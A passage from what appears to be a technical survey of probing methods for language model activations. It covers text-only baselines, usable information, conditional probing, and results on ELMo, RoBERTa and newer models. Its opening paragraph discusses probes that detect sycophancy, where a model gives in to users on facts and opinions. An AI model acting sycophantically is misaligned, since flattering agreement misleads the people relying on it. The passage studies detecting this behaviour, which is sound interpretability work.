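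The baseline is also relevant to Baez and colleagues' main finding. Gemma's probes transferred well between facts and opinions, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.91, while Llama's dropped to 0.61 and 0.70. They infer that Gemma has a largely unified representation of sycophancy and Llama has two distinct ones. Gemma might instead use the same phrases whenever it gives in, while Llama uses different phrases for facts and opinions. A transfer floor like Garg's, with a TF-IDF classifier trained on one kind of dispute and tested on the other, would help distinguish these explanations. The steering experiments by Baez and colleagues show the same contrast between the two models and don't depend on how well a probe detects phrasing, so they make the phrasing explanation less likely for the result as a whole.

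An average over categories can hide one where a text baseline outperforms the probe. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes to identify the kind of reasoning in each passage of a model's chain of thought. The probes beat the strongest text baseline on average in all three models, but the text baseline was slightly better at identifying decomposition (breaking a problem into parts), because models tend to use stock phrases when they do it.

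Queries with misleading wording give a more direct comparison. One such query in *Structured but Silent* is about how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests that the model must look up live data, but the query already contains the number. The bag-of-words classifier did far worse than the probe on these queries, and the other text baselines did no better. A classifier that also counts runs of three to five characters got 36% right and one built on sentence embeddings got 37%, while probes on four models got 58% to 62%.

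The classifier with added character counts was the best text baseline on ordinary queries, at 86%, but the worst on misleading ones. Adding features to a text baseline makes it a stricter test within a dataset, but not necessarily on texts with misleading wording.

### What n-grams miss

An n-gram classifier learns nothing about words that are missing from its training data. If "Marseille" appears in training and "Lyon" does not, the classifier gives "Lyon" a weight of zero. A probe on averaged embeddings gives it the score $w \cdot e_{\text{Lyon}}$, which will be close to the score for "Marseille" if the two vectors are similar. The embedding-layer baseline can therefore use similarity between words, which includes some of what the model learned in pretraining. This matters most when the training set is small and many test words are new.

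The moral-valence probes in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* show what can go wrong without a text-only baseline. The paper's sentence pairs contrast words such as "protect" and "humiliate", or "innocent" and "guilty". The probes were trained on three types of sentence and tested on a fourth that shares almost none of these words. They scored 84.8% on average, and a bag-of-words classifier scored 59.8%. The paper concludes from this that the model derives moral valence from context.

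The bag-of-words classifier was bound to do badly because most of the words that mattered were missing from its training data. The embeddings of "protect" and "innocent" may well share a favourable direction, and those of "humiliate" and "guilty" an unfavourable one. If so, a probe on averaged embeddings could transfer without any context. The paper's probes start at the output of the first block, so its results do not show how much of the 25-point gap this would explain.

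| Cue | Averaged embeddings | N-gram counts |
|---|---|---|
| One telling word | Yes | Yes |
| A short phrase or local word order | No | Yes, if the n-grams are long enough |
| Spelling, such as a name ending in "-ville" | As far as the embeddings reflect it | Yes, with character n-grams |
| Length | Indirectly | If the counts are not rescaled for length |
| A new word that resembles a familiar one in meaning | Yes | Only if the two share characters |
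| A match between distant words, such as a city and its country | Not with a linear probe | Not with a linear classifier |

Neither baseline is always stricter. They scored almost the same on the ten emotions in *From Encoding to Generation*. On world places, Garg's spelling floor of 0.61 is slightly above the 0.50 to 0.59 that Barenholtz obtained from static word embeddings, though the two used different test sets and regression methods, so the order could change in a direct comparison. Still, the similar scores suggest that some of what looks like stored geographic knowledge in Barenholtz's result may instead be patterns that place names share, such as Spanish words in the names of Latin American towns, which a regression can learn from the training labels.

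A middle-layer probe may beat an n-gram baseline because the embeddings already stored the relevant facts, or beat an averaged-embedding baseline because attention combined words into phrases. A classifier trained on the n-gram counts and averaged embeddings together controls for both possibilities and is harder to beat than either baseline alone.

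## How much does a middle layer add to the embeddings?

The simplest way to measure what a middle layer adds is to subtract the layer 0 score from the middle-layer score. But this gives only the net change, and context may become easier for a probe to read with depth while the words themselves become harder to read, so the gain and loss can cancel.

### When gains and losses cancel

Suppose a researcher probes for part of speech on 100 tokens. For 90 of them, the word alone determines the tag. The other 10 are words in a less common use, so their tags depend on context. The layer 0 probe gives every word its most common tag, so it gets only those 10 wrong. The middle-layer probe gets all 10 right because attention has brought in the context, but it mislabels 10 of the other 90 because word identity is harder to decode at that layer.

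| Probe input | Correct of the 90 that the word determines | Correct of the 10 that need context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Middle layer | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Both | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Subtracting the embedding probe's accuracy from the middle-layer probe's gives 0, which misses what the middle layer adds. A probe that receives both vectors gets all 100 tokens right, 10 more than the embedding probe alone. A linear probe can do this by adding the evidence from the two vectors, as long as the middle layer's evidence is strong for the 10 ambiguous tokens and weak for the 10 that only the embedding probe gets right.

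Hewitt and colleagues imagine a more extreme layer that encodes only the tags that word identity does not determine. A probe on this layer would score far below the embedding-layer baseline, although the layer encodes exactly the part of the property that requires context.

Partial cancellation also occurs in real measurements. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) predicted whether a 2.6-billion-parameter model would answer grade-school maths problems correctly. Six surface features, covering length and the model's confidence in its tokens, gave an AUROC of 0.731. Hidden states gave 0.745, and both together gave 0.797. Subtracting the surface-feature score from the hidden-state score gives a difference of only 0.014, but adding the hidden states to the surface features raises AUROC by 0.066. Kirin later found that the point where the text was cut off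 depended on the correct answer, so these numbers are better as an example of the arithmetic than as evidence about the model.

### How accuracy can rise when information cannot

The data-processing inequality seems to rule out any gain from processing. For any function $t$ applied to an input $X$, and any label $Y$,

$$I(t(X); Y) \leq I(X; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about a statement's truth than the text does.

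Attention can bring new information to the one position a probe reads, but accuracy can rise even when the probe reads a whole layer, as in Alain and Bengio's image network. Mutual information doesn't measure how hard it is to work out a label from a layer, and that difficulty can change between layers.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But a reader with realistic computing power can predict the topic only from the plain version, so decryption makes the existing information usable without adding any.

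To measure usable information, Xu and colleagues restrict the predictor to a family $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains once the best member of the family has the input is the V-entropy, and the reduction in uncertainty is the V-information:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

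Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ assigns to the correct label, and $\varnothing$ means that the probe has no input. The expectation is the cross-entropy loss that probe training minimises, so the loss on test data estimates the V-entropy. With balanced true-or-false labels, a probe without input has an entropy of 1 bit. A probe that always assigns the correct label a probability of 90% leaves 0.15 bits of uncertainty, so the input provides 0.85 bits of usable information.

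For the four statements that pair Paris and Tokyo with France and Japan, the averaged embeddings determine each label completely, so their mutual information with truth is 1 bit. But the best linear probe gives every statement a 50% probability of being true, so the usable information is zero. If a later block computes whether the city and country match and writes the answer along one direction, the usable information can rise to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same.

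A layer-wise accuracy curve shows how accessible a property is to one family of probes at the positions they read. If the family included every possible function, V-information, the information usable by that family, would equal mutual information. For linear probes that predict a number with a fixed Gaussian error, V-information is proportional to R², so the R² curves for latitude and longitude also measure usable information.

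### Should a probe measure all the information?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* takes the opposite view and defines probing as estimating mutual information. On that definition, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate. The paper also proves that BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself, assuming that no two words in context have identical vectors. Under that assumption, the sentence can be recovered from its vectors, so they lose no information, and by the data-processing inequality they cannot add any. The paper concludes that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but nothing about the model's representations.

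The same paper measures how much context adds by subtracting the uncertainty left by BERT from the uncertainty left by fastText, a set of static word embeddings. For part of speech, the gain was positive in only 5 of 11 languages. In Turkish it was −0.13 bits, because fastText left 0.23 bits and BERT left 0.36. The gain could not be negative if mutual information were computed exactly, since BERT's vector also identifies the word. The paper attributes the negative values to training on limited data. The −0.13 cannot measure what BERT adds to the word, because a probe given both vectors could ignore BERT's and stay at 0.23 bits.

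Hewitt and colleagues reply that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. If a model numbered every sentence and output only the number, its output would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors, but a simple probe could not use it to predict the property. They see the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how a property is encoded. A linear probe, for example, tests whether the property is encoded linearly.

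*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* narrows the disagreement by accepting that BERT may make syntax easier to extract. It calls for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction and mentions Xu and colleagues' theory of usable information as a possible one. Usable information is more helpful than mutual information for layer-wise curves, because the mutual information between the full set of activations and the label can never increase with depth.

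### Conditional probing, step by step

Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing gives the probe both the baseline and the deeper layer, and so credits the layer only for what the baseline lacks.

1. Choose a baseline vector $B$, such as the word's layer 0 embedding, and a family of probes.
2. Train a probe on $[B; 0]$, which is the baseline followed by a block of zeros as long as the deeper layer's vector. The zeros only keep the input the same size.
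3. Train another probe on $[B; h^l]$, the baseline followed by the activation at layer $l$.
4. Score both probes on held-out data and subtract the first score from the second.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at every layer.

If the score is the negative of the loss in bits, the two ways of using a baseline estimate different quantities:

$$\text{subtraction} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h^l)$$

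$$\text{conditional probing} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h^l)$$

The conditional result exceeds the subtraction by $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h^l) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h^l)$. This is how much the embedding would help a probe that already has layer $l$, so it measures the information in the embedding that the probe can no longer get from that layer. In theory, neither this quantity nor the conditional gain can be negative, because a probe can ignore an input by giving it zero weight.

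### What ELMo and RoBERTa lose with depth

Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes for five properties: coarse and fine part-of-speech tags, dependency labels (a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object), named entities, and the sentiment of film reviews. They found the following gains in ELMo, measured in bits.

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
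|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Layer 1 scores higher than layer 2 on part of speech, by 0.04 bits under subtraction and 0.02 under conditional probing. Hewitt and Liang had suspected that layer 1 did better because word identity was easier to extract there, and this explains about half of the gap. For dependency labels, the gap shrinks from 0.18 to 0.13 bits, so most of it comes from context.

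In the sentiment row, the conditional gain at layer 1 is 0.01 bits below the result of the subtraction. That should be impossible, so the estimates are not precise enough for differences of that size to mean much.

RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, gives a longer curve. The gains below are differences, in bits, between the losses Hewitt and colleagues report.

| Property | Measure | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
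|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | Subtraction | 0.219 | 0.207 | 0.175 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | Conditional | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| Dependency label | Subtraction | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.722 |
| Dependency label | Conditional | 0.873 | 0.868 | 0.784 |
| Named entities | Subtraction | 0.224 | 0.223 | 0.200 |
| Named entities | Conditional | 0.227 | 0.220 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | Subtraction | 0.098 | 0.176 | 0.060 |
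| Sentiment | Conditional | 0.090 | 0.177 | 0.076 |

Between layers 4 and 12, RoBERTa's advantage over the embeddings on part of speech falls by a fifth when measured by subtraction, but by only 3% when measured by conditional probing. Nearly all of the decline is therefore in information that the embeddings already provided, and the information that comes from context remains usable up to the last layer. For sentiment, conditioning barely changes the curve, so the information that the embeddings lack does become less accessible near the output.

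Adding the embedding to the probe's input has a small effect on accuracy. At layer 12, the part-of-speech probe scores 96.9% without the embedding and 97.5% with it, compared with 90.8% at layer 0. The gain over layer 0 is therefore 6.1 points by subtraction and 6.7 by conditional probing. Conditional probing matters most when a middle layer barely beats the baseline or falls below it.

### Word identity in newer models

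In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) looked for a similar loss in 25 models, from BERT to 7- and 8-billion-parameter models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained probes to identify a word's lexeme (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

For English, linear probes identified the lexeme with 80% to 100% accuracy in the early layers, and accuracy declined with depth. It declined most steeply in BERT-style models and least in large GPT-style models. Average accuracy across the models tested in each language fell from 95% to 25% for Turkish but stayed between 60% and 80% in the later layers for Russian and Chinese. Probes identified inflection with about 90% accuracy or better at most depths in every language except Turkish, where accuracy was slightly lower.

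Some of the contrast may come from task difficulty. Li and Subramani point out that there are far more lexemes than inflections, and that rare words account for most of the errors. The decline is also not steady in every study. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found that token identity became partly readable again after the middle layers. Even so, if a property depends partly on word identity, subtracting the embedding baseline is likely to give a deep layer in a current model less credit than it deserves.

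Li and Subramani also ran a control task with random labels. Selectivity was close to zero for lexemes and between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection. They take the low value as a sign that surface correlations drive the lexeme scores. Low selectivity is almost unavoidable for lexemes, because a lexeme is nearly a fixed label for each word form, so memorisation helps on both the real task and the control task.

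### Limits of the method

Adding the baseline to a layer of the same width doubles the number of inputs and makes overfitting more likely. With 4,096 dimensions per vector, a linear probe has 8,192 weights, often fitted to only one or two thousand statements. Overfitting lowers the joint probe's test score, so the measured gain may be too small or even negative. Pairing each baseline vector with the activation from a randomly chosen other text is a better way to measure how much the extra dimensions lower the score than padding it with zeros, as in $[B; 0]$, because a probe cannot overfit to a constant.

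The probe can also neglect one half of its input, especially if the other half has far more dimensions. Kirin's hidden-state vectors had 24,576 dimensions, compared with six surface features on the maths problems, and Kirin reduced them with principal component analysis before training a probe. Differences in scale cause a similar problem. Li and Subramani found activations as large as about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Without standardisation, a shared penalty on large weights would make the probe rely on the hidden states and neglect the embeddings.

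In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) train a separate classifier on each source of information instead of joining the vectors, then train a final classifier on the resulting scores. Adding the hidden states adds only one input to this final classifier. However, the hidden-state probe is trained without the baseline, so it may use its capacity on information the baseline already provides rather than on information the baseline lacks.

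#### The result depends on the probe family

A conditional gain of zero means only that the type of probe tested found nothing new in the activations. Garg trained probes to predict the Othello board, conditioning them on a record of who had placed each disc and when. When classifying squares as black, white or empty, linear probes scored 76.8% with the placement record alone, 74.5% with the model's activations alone and 76.7% with both. The activations scored 2.3 points lower than the record, but they could still have contained information that the record lacked. Adding them to the record changed accuracy by −0.1 points, so the linear probe found no such information.

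The same test on the same model gave a gain of 18 points with the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", which suit a linear probe better.

#### The baseline may omit neighbouring words

In the part-of-speech experiments, $B$ is the embedding of one word, so a deeper layer can show a gain merely because aggregation has brought information about the neighbouring words to that position. For example, a word after "the" is unlikely to be a verb, and a probe could learn this from a copy of "the" even if the model did no grammatical analysis. Including the neighbours' embeddings in $B$ would remove that part of the gain.

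A richer baseline can reduce the gain from adding hidden states. Li and colleagues predicted errors in multiple-choice answers from the prompt, the chosen option, the model's token probabilities and its agreement across repeated samples. Adding hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B raised AUROC by 0.060. The gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of the response.

#### The data may leave little to add

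Li and colleagues also tested whether hidden states help detect invented identifiers, such as catalogue numbers for software weaknesses. The hidden states predicted errors better on this task than on multiple choice, but adding them to the baseline raised AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.004 for Llama. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, which left almost no room for improvement.

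A gain can also shrink because the input is less informative. In Garg's simulated meta-analyses, switching to noisier studies cut the conditional gain in R² from 0.58 to 0.31. The largest gain a linear probe could achieve also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the share of that gain recovered stayed at about 0.95.

### Conditioning a truth probe on the whole sentence

For a truth probe that reads the final token, the same token at layer 0 is useless as a baseline if every statement ends in a full stop. With the mean-pooled embedding of the whole statement as $B$ instead, the quantity to measure is

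$$\text{gain at layer } l = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, x_n^l)$$

A positive gain means that a linear probe can get information from the final token at layer $l$ that it cannot get from the average of the word embeddings. That information could be word order, a phrase, or whether a city and country belong together, so the gain alone does not show that the probe detects truth. Adding n-gram counts to $B$ would also account for short phrases.

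The same design would show how much layer 11 adds to the embeddings for the ten emotions in *From Encoding to Generation*, where the layer 11 probe classified 73 more texts correctly than the embedding-layer probe. If layer 11 missed 40 of the texts that the embeddings got right, a combination that was right whenever either probe was right would classify 113 more texts correctly than the embedding-layer probe alone.

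No paper on truth probes appears to have conditioned on the model's own averaged embeddings. Garg compares truth probes with n-gram classifiers but trains the two separately, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* subtracts the score of its strongest text baseline from the probe's peak score. Kirin and Li and colleagues come closer by adding hidden states to a baseline to predict whether an answer is correct, but their baselines use text, confidence scores and other surface features rather than embeddings.

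The sentiment experiment by Hewitt and colleagues is the closest precedent. It conditions on averaged embeddings, but it also averages the deeper layer. On RoBERTa, accuracy rose from 80.8% with the embeddings alone to 87.5% with layer 5 or 6 added.
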